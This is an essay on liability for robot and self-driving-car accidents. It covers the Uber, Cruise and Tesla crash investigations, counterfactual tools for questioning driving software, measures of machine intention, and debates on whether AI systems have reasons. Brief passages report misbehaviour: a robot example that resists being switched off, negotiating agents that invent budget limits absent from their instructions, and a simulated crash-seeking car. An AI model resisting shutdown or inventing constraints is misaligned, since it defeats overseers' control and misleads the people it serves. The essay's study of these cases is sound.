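On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the first official findings, as summarised in *Savvy* (2024), the car's sensors detected her six seconds before impact. Its software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and did not determine that the car had to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact.

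The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, adjusted these times slightly in its final report of November 2019 and traced the delay to Uber's design. Whenever the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once it detected the emergency, it waited another second before acting, because Uber wanted to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

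Investigators got the sequence of classifications from the log and the rest from Uber's engineers and documents. This evidence made a strong case against the company without anyone having to explain why a neural network mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, since Uber could have designed the rest of the software to cope with that mistake. If a single learned policy had controlled the car, investigators might have found no list of classifications and no one-second delay written into the code.

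Other records concerned the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. A camera inside the car showed that she had looked down for about a third of the journey, and a streaming company's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. Her lawyers replied that she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device. The video showed where her eyes were pointing, but it was hard to tell from it what she was looking at. This matters because Uber would bear much more of the blame if she had been doing a task the company expected of her.

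The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight. A prosecutor had already decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The prosecutor also doubted that the car's video of the road showed the scene accurately, and asked for expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen. Vasquez, whom a camera in the car had recorded, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, although the investigation had exposed Uber's mistakes in detail.

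### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. From the car's data, Exponent concluded that the software had registered a collision but wrongly classed it as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view while the car was dragging her. The human driver, who fled, was responsible for the first impact. But the dragging resulted from how Cruise's car responded, and Exponent thought an attentive human would have realised that something had happened and checked before driving on.

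Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company was slow to tell regulators about it. According to a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, staff played the video in meetings with officials but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen that footage, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise had also left the dragging out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it agreed to pay that regulator $1.5 million, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

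Both federal penalties were for Cruise's account of the crash, not for how its car drove. No advance in explainable AI would have helped, because the car had recorded the decisive facts and people at the company had watched the recording. Regulators needed the complete recording and someone willing to tell them what was in it.

### Tesla's crash data

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

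Her family and Angulo sued in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla said it could not find the most detailed record of the crash. An expert for the claimants then recovered data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla's lawyers conceded that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied hiding it. The claimants used the recovered data to argue that the car's cameras had detected the hazards ahead and that Autopilot should have done more to warn McGee.

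In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say exactly how much the recovered data contributed. The claimants also relied on evidence that didn't come from the car, about how Tesla had advertised Autopilot and where it allowed drivers to use it.

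Records from Teslas have also counted against drivers. US investigators reported in 2026 that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot. After another fatal crash in Texas, in 2021, local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB recovered the event data recorder from the burnt car and found that someone had pressed the accelerator almost to the floor. Video from a home security camera showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, and medical tests showed that he had been drinking.

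But proof of an override does not settle who was responsible. McGee had also overridden Autopilot, and the jury still found Tesla one-third responsible. An override record shows how the driver used the pedals, but to decide whether the manufacturer shares the blame, a court also has to ask what the driver believed the car would do and whether the manufacturer encouraged that belief.

### Robots that are not cars

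Investigations of other robots are much harder to find. Winfield and colleagues searched for accidents involving robots that work among the public. They knew only from a national newspaper report that a security robot had bruised a child's leg at the Stanford Shopping Center in California in July 2016. The parents of the 16-month-old boy said that the robot knocked him down and ran over his foot without stopping. Knightscope, the manufacturer, said that the robot had swerved to avoid him and that he had run backwards into it. The company also said that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration alert and that its motors had not reported a fault, as they would have if the robot had met an obstacle.

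Knightscope's evidence is consistent with its account, but also with sensors too crude to detect a toddler's foot. An independent investigator could have tested that second possibility by pushing the same model of robot over a dummy foot and reading the log. No public body published an investigation, so the data was interpreted only by Knightscope, which might have been to blame.

Drone crashes are better investigated because drones count as aircraft. In December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones fell from about 200 feet at a test site in Oregon, without injuring anyone. According to NTSB records, false readings from a laser sensor caused the software to register a landing and cut the power. An earlier model had switches that confirmed contact with the ground. Amazon had removed them, but disputed that they would have prevented the crashes. Because Amazon designed, owned and operated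 the drones, investigators didn't have to divide the blame. If a shop had bought the drones and flown them in heavy rain against the manufacturer's advice, the two companies could still have disputed much of the responsibility, even with the same log.

### Who found the answers, and who held the data

Investigators did not rely on a robot's own statement of its reasons in any of these cases. The machines supplied measurements, classifications and video, which were often indispensable. Without them, nobody would have known that Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg, or that Cruise's car registered the wrong kind of collision. People then worked out what the records meant, usually with help from the engineers who had built the system. Most of the evidence about negligence came from other sources, including company documents, interviews, phone records and advertising. These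 cases support the view that fair blame requires an explanation of what the machine did, but they count against the stronger claim that the machine must provide it.

Lack of access to the data was a more common obstacle than lack of a stated reason. Manufacturers or operators held the most important records in almost every case. Uber cooperated with the NTSB, which has legal powers to obtain evidence. The claimants against Tesla had no such powers of their own and needed a lawsuit and a skilled expert. The boy's parents in California had only Knightscope's account. Under a new EU rule, courts will presume a product is defective if its manufacturer defies a court's disclosure order. The rule covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it will help only people who can afford to sue. The new UN regulation also leaves some questions about access open.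 In May 2026 the experts responsible for the recording rules were still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" data means, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A simple improvement would be for robots to send a sealed copy of the record to an independent body as soon as they detect an accident. This is technically feasible, since Tesla's car sent its record to the company within minutes. Privacy is a more serious objection, because a home robot may record images and sound in someone's bedroom. Sending only the minutes around the accident would reduce the intrusion, but in a case like Rose's, where the robot detected no accident, it would send nothing.

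Better access to the records would still not explain why the software misidentified what it saw. The records from Tempe show that the software mistook Herzberg for a vehicle, but not what about her, the bicycle or the light caused the mistake. Uber's design was bad enough that investigators could criticise it without knowing this. If the rest of the software had been sound, the case against the company might have depended on whether a reasonable test would have exposed the error. To find out, somebody would have had to run the network again on altered versions of the scene.

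## Can investigators test what a robot would have done otherwise?

If software was driving when a car crashed, investigators can find out what it would have done in other circumstances, such as if the other car had not been signalling, by putting the changed facts into the same program. A human driver asked the same question may not know the answer, or may lie. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) built a tool for this called soid, described in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*. An investigator uses it to query a robot's program about one scenario at a time, basing each query on the last answer, as a lawyer does in cross-examination. The answers are proofs about the code, so they don't depend on the robot's own account of its reasons.

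### Questioning the program

The investigator needs the program's code and its log. She picks a critical moment from the log, such as when a car moved into a junction, and can then ask three kinds of question. With a factual query, she asks what the program did with the inputs it actually had. With a "might" query, she asks whether it would have acted in a certain way in at least one of a set of altered scenarios. With a "would" query, she asks whether it would have done so in all of them.

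The log for that moment is essentially a list of equations, such as "other car's position = 1.376" and "other car's signal = right". To form a counterfactual, the investigator changes one value and keeps the rest. If she replaces 1.376 with 1.250, she is asking what the program would have done if the other car had been in a slightly different place. She can also use a range, such as 1.0 to 1.5. Soid then excludes the original scenario, so the answer can't be based on what really happened.

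Next, soid runs the program with symbols in place of the values she left open, and records the conditions under which the program takes each branch. This technique, called symbolic execution, turns the program's behaviour in those scenarios into a logical formula. A solver, software that works out whether a formula can be true, then checks the formula against the action she asked about. It supplies an example scenario if the answer to a "might" query is yes, or an exception if the answer to a "would" query is no. She adds the result to a list of established facts and chooses her next question. Judson and colleagues call this the CLEAR loop, short for counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement. The investigator decides when to stop and makes the judgement about blame herself.

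A proof is stronger than a handful of reruns because the solver covers every value in a range. An examiner who tests a braking rule with a pedestrian at four distances may miss an exception between two of them.

Soid also analyses the whole program, not just the trained part. Judson and colleagues tested it on a non-robotic program that estimates health risk from height and weight. The trained model was sound, but the program expected metres and kilograms and received inches and pounds, so it wrongly classed a patient as low risk. Testing the model alone would have missed the mistake. In a robot, a mistake like this could shift the blame from the company that trained a component to the company that installed it.

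### Three cars that made the same move

In the main example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way. The self-driving car's software registers that the other car is signalling a right turn, and the self-driving car moves forward. The other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault because it did not have the right of way, but how serious its fault is depends on what kind of car it is.

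A reasonable car drives carefully, and it relied on the signal as many people would. An impatient car disregards the risk of a crash. A crash-seeking car looks for chances to hit other cars without breaking traffic laws too blatantly, perhaps for insurance fraud, and drives on if it finds none.

All three cars make the same move. The reasonable car and the crash-seeking car would also give the same explanation, that moving was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. That explanation could be true even for the crash-seeking car, which may have moved on because the signal suggested there would be nobody to hit. So a faithful explanation of one action can still leave out what matters most about the machine. Investigators can tell the three cars apart by asking two counterfactual questions.

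| Car | Could a different turn signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling? | What this suggests about the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable** | Yes | No | The software took the signal into account. The manufacturer can put some of the blame on the other driver, but must defend a design that relies on signals when it lacks the right of way. |
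| **Impatient** | No | No | The car would have moved whatever the signal, so the manufacturer can't say that the signal misled it. This is strong evidence of careless design or testing. |
| **Crash-seeking** | No | Yes | The car would have given up its turn to lure the other car into its path. Somebody may have built or altered it to cause crashes, which could lead to prosecution. |

These patterns are evidence about the software, but a court would need more evidence before drawing conclusions about people. The log contains only what the software registered, so if the other car was not really signalling, the reasonable car's manufacturer would have to answer for a faulty detector. Training might also produce crash-seeking behaviour that nobody wanted. Judson and colleagues leave open how the law should treat a machine that behaves as if it intended harm when its makers did not.

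A further example, described but not tested, concerns how to divide the blame between two machines. A roadside system mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and sends a self-driving car a misleading warning. A truck hides the pedestrian until it is too late, and the car hits him. The investigator asks whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, much of the blame belongs with the roadside system. If both are no, the car made little use of the warnings, and the roadside system's mistake hardly mattered.

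### Results and limits

Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a car in a simulated junction by rewarding them for different things. The reasonable car lost many points for crashing. The impatient car lost none. The crash-seeking car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing its journey. (An investigator who obtained that scoring rule from the company's files would hardly need soid.)

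The tool distinguished the three cars by their different patterns of results, although its tests were looser than the two questions in the table. The first test checked whether any other turn signal would have kept a car still, which took about eight seconds. Only the reasonable car would have stayed put. The next test also varied the other car's position and took between two and five minutes. The crash-seeking car would sometimes have waited, and the impatient car never would. The reasonable car would sometimes have waited too, because this test still included the signals that had kept it still in the first.

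The most obvious limit is access to the code, which the manufacturer usually holds. A court can order disclosure, but the investigator must also be sure that she has the version that was running at the time and that nobody has altered the log. Soid also assumes that the program always does the same thing given the same inputs.

A bigger problem for learned robots is that the simulated cars received named inputs, such as "signal" and "position", which investigators could change. A single learned policy that works directly from camera images has no such inputs. Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work. Their queries ran 20 to 30 times slower when one number could vary over a range, which suggests that proving anything about every possible version of an image would be hard. For now, the method best suits modular robots, and the part of their software that decides what to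 do about objects already identified.

Soid also keeps the robot's surroundings fixed while the program computes its decision. It can prove that a car would have braked, but not that braking would have prevented the collision, which a court also needs to know to decide causation.

### Replaying the crash

Investigators can simulate a crash to test whether it would still have happened with different software. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a simple method in which the software under test drives one car and the other vehicle follows a fixed path. Each result gets one of five grades, from a crash to a risk-free encounter, based on how close the vehicles came to colliding. The method is meant for testing cars before they go on sale, but the grades would also help in court. If changing the software turns a crash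 into a near miss, that is weak evidence that the change would have prevented the crash, because a small error in the reconstruction could reverse the result.

Negligence claims raise the different question of whether a competent driver would have avoided the collision. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses it by replaying computer-generated collisions with a standard driver model in place of the tested software. If the model avoids the collision, it was preventable, but it may have been preventable even if the model crashes too. The model can only change its speed along the recorded path, and another driver might have braked earlier or swerved. The method can therefore undercount preventable collisions, and a manufacturer can't use a replay in which the model also crashes to prove that nobody could have stopped in time.

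Fixing the other vehicle's path can also create unrealistic collisions. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving programs in the same scenes twice, once with the surrounding traffic repeating its recorded movements and once with traffic that could react. When traffic could react, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs, while those that were its fault hardly changed. Of the 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles during replay, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had rarely braked hard beforehand. Most likely, the cars behind kept to their recorded movements even when the car in front was going more slowly than in the recording.

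Replay is therefore most trustworthy over short periods. In the Tempe case, investigators could use it to test whether Uber's car would have hit Elaine Herzberg without the one-second delay before braking. It seems fair to assume that she would have kept to her recorded path for that second. If the altered car had started slowing down five seconds earlier, she might have noticed and hurried or stopped, and investigators would have to guess how she would have reacted.

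### Measuring intention from behaviour

Some of the researchers behind soid also tried to measure how far a machine's behaviour looks intentional. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) defines "intention" narrowly, as the state of the world that a machine's behaviour is directed towards. The method compares a car's driving policy with the policies most and least likely to cause a collision from the same position.

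Let *P* be the probability of a collision under the car's own policy, and *P*max and *P*min the highest and lowest probabilities under any reasonable policy. The *scope of agency* is *P*max − *P*min, which is how much difference the car's choices could make. The *intention quotient* is (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). If the probability of a collision is 10% under the safest policy, 90% under the most dangerous and 70% under the car's own, the scope of agency is 0.8 and the intention quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. To score a whole incident, the method averages the quotient across the incident's moments, giving more weight to those when the car's choices mattered more.

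Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. If the scope of agency was at least 0.5, they counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18 because by then it could do little to affect the outcome, so they varied the grip of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Adding 20 altered scenarios raised the quotient to 0.84 and brought the scope of agency just up to 0.5. By their rules, this was evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. The analysis took about five minutes.

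They then compared this policy with two others in the same crash. The final scores were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The policy that scored 0.53 was still undecided after 100 scenarios, and whether it counts as intentional depends on where someone sets the threshold. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which describes a later version of the method, cautions that a high quotient at a single moment may have another explanation.

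A high score also can't reliably separate malice from recklessness, because a car that ignores pedestrians altogether may drive much like one that is trying to hit them. Judson and colleagues' question about waiting at the junction separates the two better, because only a car looking for a crash has a reason to give up its turn. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show what the machine took to be true, and so provides incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires an accurate model of the surroundings, with probabilities for how the pedestrian will move, and investigators would first have to translate a neural network into a form that the software can analyse.

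### Scoring each party's causal responsibility

Counterfactuals can also show how much each party's conduct mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's conduct would decide the outcome. Conduct that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If she wins 11–0, each scores 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result.

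Kiener's crash in the fog required both the software error and the poor tyres, so correcting either would have prevented it. Nothing else has to change, so *k* is 0 and both faults score 1.

Suppose that in Rose's flat the ruined sensors and the lost connection were each enough to stop the alarm. Repairing the sensors would then have made a difference only if the connection had also worked. Imagining a working connection is one change, so *k* is 1 and the sensors score 1/2. The connection scores 1/2 by the same reasoning. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gets the same numbers for a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Each scores 1 if the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, and 1/2 if either would have been enough.

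Scores of 1/2 and 1/2 don't tell a court to divide the damages equally. In the fog case, the two scores of 1 add up to 2, and a court can't make two parties pay 200% of the damages. The scores also don't measure how careless each party was. Suppose that the Tesla crash in Key Largo would not have happened if George McGee had watched the road, or if Autopilot had warned him properly. Both failures would score 1, yet the jury held McGee about twice as responsible as Tesla. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to each party, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the harm.

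Another difficulty is that the measure scores events, not people or companies, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes. In Rose's case, the same manufacturer might be to blame for both the weak sensors and the single wireless link, and the formula gives no way to combine the two scores. The paper reports an experiment in which the measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than a simple test of whether the outcome would have changed. The measure therefore describes reasonably well how people think about shared causes, but it does not provide a rule for dividing money.

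The scores also depend on how someone models the accident. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that records only who threw makes both of them causes, but a better one that includes whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy a score of 0. Similarly, if the sensors missed Rose's fall, the robot never tried to send an alarm, and a model that includes this step could give the lost connection 0 instead of 1/2. The manufacturer and the retirement complex would each propose the model that suited them. Halpern regards the scores' dependence on the model as an advantage, because it makes people argue openly about which model fits the facts.

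The facts often fit several models. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which its owner later finds broken. The log shows that the robot bumped into something 15 seconds after its last collision. It normally takes about 30 seconds to cross the room and 5 to turn a corner, so it probably did not hit a wall. It may have hit the vase, or a cat that then jumped into the vase. Kacianka and colleagues would combine the log with knowledge of the robot and the room to list possible causes and suspects. The suspects could include an owner who ignored the instructions, the manufacturer or the supplier of a faulty part, and people would still decide who was liable.

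Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, to account for what a party knew. It is the average of the possible responsibility scores, weighted by how likely each seemed before the party acted. Suppose a manufacturer releases braking software believing there is a 10% chance that it will be the decisive fault in a certain kind of crash, and that otherwise it will play no part. Its degree of blame for such a crash is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If a test it skipped would have raised the estimate to 80%, its degree of blame is 0.8 by the standard of what it should have known. The formula works with either figure, so lawyers would have to argue about whether a careful company would have run the test.

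## Can a learned system have reasons to give?

With the right software, an investigator can prove that a car would have stayed still if a turn signal had been different. Many philosophers would still deny that the signal was the car's *reason* for moving. On their view, a machine that learned its behaviour has no reasons, so any reasons it gives are made up. If they are right, and fair blame depends on the machine's reasons, better recorders won't help investigators assign blame fairly.

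The objection that a learned system cannot give reasons combines three claims. The first is that its choices have causes but no reasons. The second is that no part of it corresponds to a consideration it weighed, such as "there is a person in the way". The third is that when it puts reasons into words, it makes no commitment that anybody can hold it to. One of these claims can be true of a robot while another is false, so they need separate answers.

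### Reasons that justify, motivate or explain

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. A *normative* reason counts in favour of an action and helps to justify it. Othello had no such reason to kill her. A *motivating* reason is what the person took to count in favour of the action, in his case her supposed infidelity. An *explanatory* reason is a fact that explains the action, here the fact that he believed she was unfaithful.

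Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, points out that if he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but is not his reason for staying away. A robot's behaviour also has explanations of this kind. Sandis calls its programming the structuring cause, while its surroundings supply the triggering cause. This distinction already helps to divide blame, because a fault in the programming suggests that the manufacturer is responsible, while the surroundings may include a lens that the owner let get dirty.

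Different legal questions require different kinds of reason. To decide whether a defect caused an injury, a court needs explanatory facts about the robot. It need not assume the robot had motives, just as it would not for a burst tyre. Negligence depends largely on normative reasons, such as whether the manufacturer had good reason to fit a second wireless link. Crimes of intent require a person's motivating reasons. Contributory fault may require them too, since stepping into a robot's path to save a child is different from doing it for a dare.

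Motives matter more for moral blame. The encyclopedia gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks, either to reduce child obesity or to benefit ministers who have invested in a low-sugar rival. The tax could be justified in both cases, but we would think worse of the government if it acted for the second reason.

The objectors chiefly deny that a robot has motivating reasons of its own, but a lawsuit seldom needs them. Such reasons matter more to somebody deciding whether to follow a machine's advice, the case that interested Baum, Mantel and colleagues. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether explainable AI should be modelled on people's motivating reasons or on explanatory ones. For accidents, explanatory reasons are the better model.

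### Causes without a point of view

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that, on both main accounts of reasons, explanations of black-box models give only causes. On the first account, a reason explanation cites the states or dispositions that led to the action. But acting for a reason also involves treating some fact as favouring the action, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to that. On the second account, a reason explanation shows the action in a good light from the agent's perspective, so the agent must have recognisable beliefs and concerns.

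Suppose a robot stops for a child, and someone asks why the child's presence was a reason to stop. A driver could say that she didn't want to hurt the child. For the robot, the truthful answer may be that it lost points for collisions in training. That explains where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't show that the robot had any concern for the child.

Graff concludes that we should treat these explanations as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much. An accident investigator can accept both points because she is looking for causes. His argument is a much bigger problem for the idea that a robot must itself account for its actions.

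Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, disagree with him. They hold that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning, and they start from the premise that people rely on these systems because of how well they perform. One could develop that premise by arguing that a care robot works well only if it responds to the facts that ought to matter, for instance by slowing down near someone who is unsteady on her feet. If it does so reliably, "it slowed down because she was unsteady" describes and predicts its behaviour better than a list of numbers would. But this argument is weakest for accidents, because they often happen when the system has not worked well. The considerations that usually guide a robot may have had no influence on the movement that injured somebody.

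In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), Schmidt follows the philosopher Helen Steward in treating human action as the exercise of a "two-way power". Someone standing at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or not, whereas a glass that is struck just breaks. Schmidt thinks that current AI systems plausibly lack this power. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would apply a less mysterious test, which is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent that can choose between alternatives. A claim against a manufacturer does not depend on which of them is right.

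The claim that a learned policy contains no identifiable considerations is easier to test. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), core aspects of virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque, in principle as well as in practice. But opacity limits what people can know about a network. It may contain a representation of "person on the floor" even if engineers can't find it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites research suggesting that some advanced systems form internal representations of the outside world. A modular car has an explicit list of objects that includes "pedestrian". So the claim is true of some robots and false of others. Even when a representation exists, it may have played no part in the robot's action. To find out, somebody has to change the representation and see whether the action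 changes too.

### Can anyone hold a robot to its word?

The third claim comes from a theory about what people do when they say they know something. Heinrichs and Knell (2021), in *Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draw on the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. If Alice says that it will rain this afternoon, Bob can cancel his barbecue on her word, and she owes him an answer if he asks how she knows. A machine can produce the same sentence but cannot take on that obligation. Heinrichs and Knell compare it with a barking dog. The barking may be good evidence that a stranger is coming, but nobody holds the dog accountable for a false alarm. They conclude that machines are tools, that their users must supply the reasons, and that no user can do so if the tool is totally opaque.

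They complained that customers cannot discuss a book with a recommendation system as they would with a bookseller, but this part of their case is outdated because language models now answer follow-up questions readily. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs among those who exchange reasons if it can give and ask for them, however complex its network is.

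A robot can answer questions about its choices without being accountable for them. Heinrichs and Knell may well be right that a robot cannot commit itself to anything, but its manufacturer can. If a robot tells its owner it will always stop when someone comes within a metre, and then runs into a guest, it can apologise but can't pay damages or lose a licence. The company that sold it can do both, and a court could treat the robot's promise as part of what the company led customers to expect. Gervais and Nay make a similar argument about contracts. If a firm presents an AI system as authorised to make deals, and someone reasonably relies on that, there is a strong case for holding the firm to the deal.

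### Inferring purpose from behaviour

Judges can't see into human minds either. Gervais and Nay use this to defend a functionalist view of legal intent, which treats it as a tool for allocating responsibility and not a report on somebody's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Criminal courts infer intent from circumstances. They also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat a machine's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while keeping responsibility with people.

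This works better for contracts than for crimes. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), one of the criminal cases they rely on, a man had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he honestly believed the casings were abandoned. His conduct was evidence of his state of mind, but his guilt depended on the state of mind itself. The comparison with companies has a similar weakness, because a court can attribute employees' intentions to a company. If nobody at a robot's manufacturer intended a collision, the court has no such intention to attribute.

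Gervais and Nay also tested how purposeful AI agents look, using software agents rather than robots. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a web server despite missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. Courts often treat such persistence in a person as a sign of purpose, but this agent's goal came from its instructions, so its persistence shows how well it pursued a purpose that somebody else had chosen. In another experiment, which is more worrying for anyone who deploys such agents, two agents negotiating software licences invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

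Ward, MacDermott and colleagues offer a more precise test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, a machine intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut across a cycle lane and knocks over a cyclist. If the robot no longer favours the shortcut once engineers guarantee that the long way round will be just as quick, it took the shortcut in order to arrive early. If the cyclist is instead guaranteed to fall whichever route the robot takes, it will presumably still prefer the shortcut, so knocking him over was a side effect.

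The test also counts the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. In one example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intentionally resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If it injured someone while resisting, its manufacturer could hardly call this a random malfunction.

Like the questions that exposed the crash-seeking car, this test works by changing the facts and watching the behaviour. But Ward and colleagues show that its results match the machine's own aims only under demanding assumptions. One is that the machine adapts as well as possible to every relevant change, which trained robots often don't do. A robot that keeps taking the shortcut after the long route becomes just as quick may have some other aim, or it may never have met that situation in training.

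Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider machines that don't plan. In model-free reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After training, it looks up the action without predicting what will follow. Ashton and Franklin compare this with human habit. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking about it still brakes intentionally. But the machine cannot explain its action, because it has no model of what its actions lead to.

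They suggest that such a machine may count as intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. A court that wanted to know what the robot was trying to achieve would then need the training data and the scoring rule as well as the log, and the manufacturer usually holds all three. Jurors would also need more help than usual. Ashton and Franklin note that we trust jurors to judge other people's intentions partly because we assume all humans share an understanding of the world.

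### People misreport their reasons too

People give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

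Several researchers argue that we apply a double standard. We accept a brief statement of reasons from a person, although nobody can trace what happened in her brain, so they conclude that we should accept one from an AI system. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects this argument because people who give a reason tend to regulate their later conduct to fit it. A carer who says she looks in on Rose every hour because Rose might fall has set herself a standard, and is more likely to look in tomorrow. A separate program that explains a robot's behaviour has no such influence on the policy it describes.

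That difference makes people's reasons a better guide to what they will do next. It helps less in explaining a past accident, because the carer may be mistaken about why she was late or have a motive to lie.

For liability, I would settle the double-standard debate by comparing how people's and machines' accounts can be checked, rather than by ranking people and machines. A lawyer can question a driver about her reasons, and jurors can compare the answers with their own experience of driving. Jurors have no experience of being a neural network, but an expert can run the network on the stored inputs a thousand times, which nobody can do with a driver. The manufacturer may also have sold thousands of robots with the same network, so one hidden fault could injure many people. It therefore seems fair to demand more evidence from the manufacturer than from a driver, in the form of records and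 tests rather than more articulate explanations from the robot.

### What giving reasons does in law

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions that explain why lawyers value reasons. Having to give reasons improves decisions by making decision-makers take more care. It supports due process, since people can challenge a decision more effectively if they know the reasons for it. It respects the human agency of both the decision-maker and the person affected. And it strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when reasons come with them.

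Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine explanations serve none of the purposes of giving reasons except lending authority to a decision. An algorithm doesn't take more care because someone may question it later, and it has no professional reputation to protect. Explainer software usually produces clues meant for experts. Most people could not use them to challenge a decision, and the company supplying the software may prefer that they don't. When a person explains a decision to someone it affects, the practice respects the agency of both. Replacing the human decision-maker removes one of them, and it is doubtful whether a machine can acknowledge the agency of the other.

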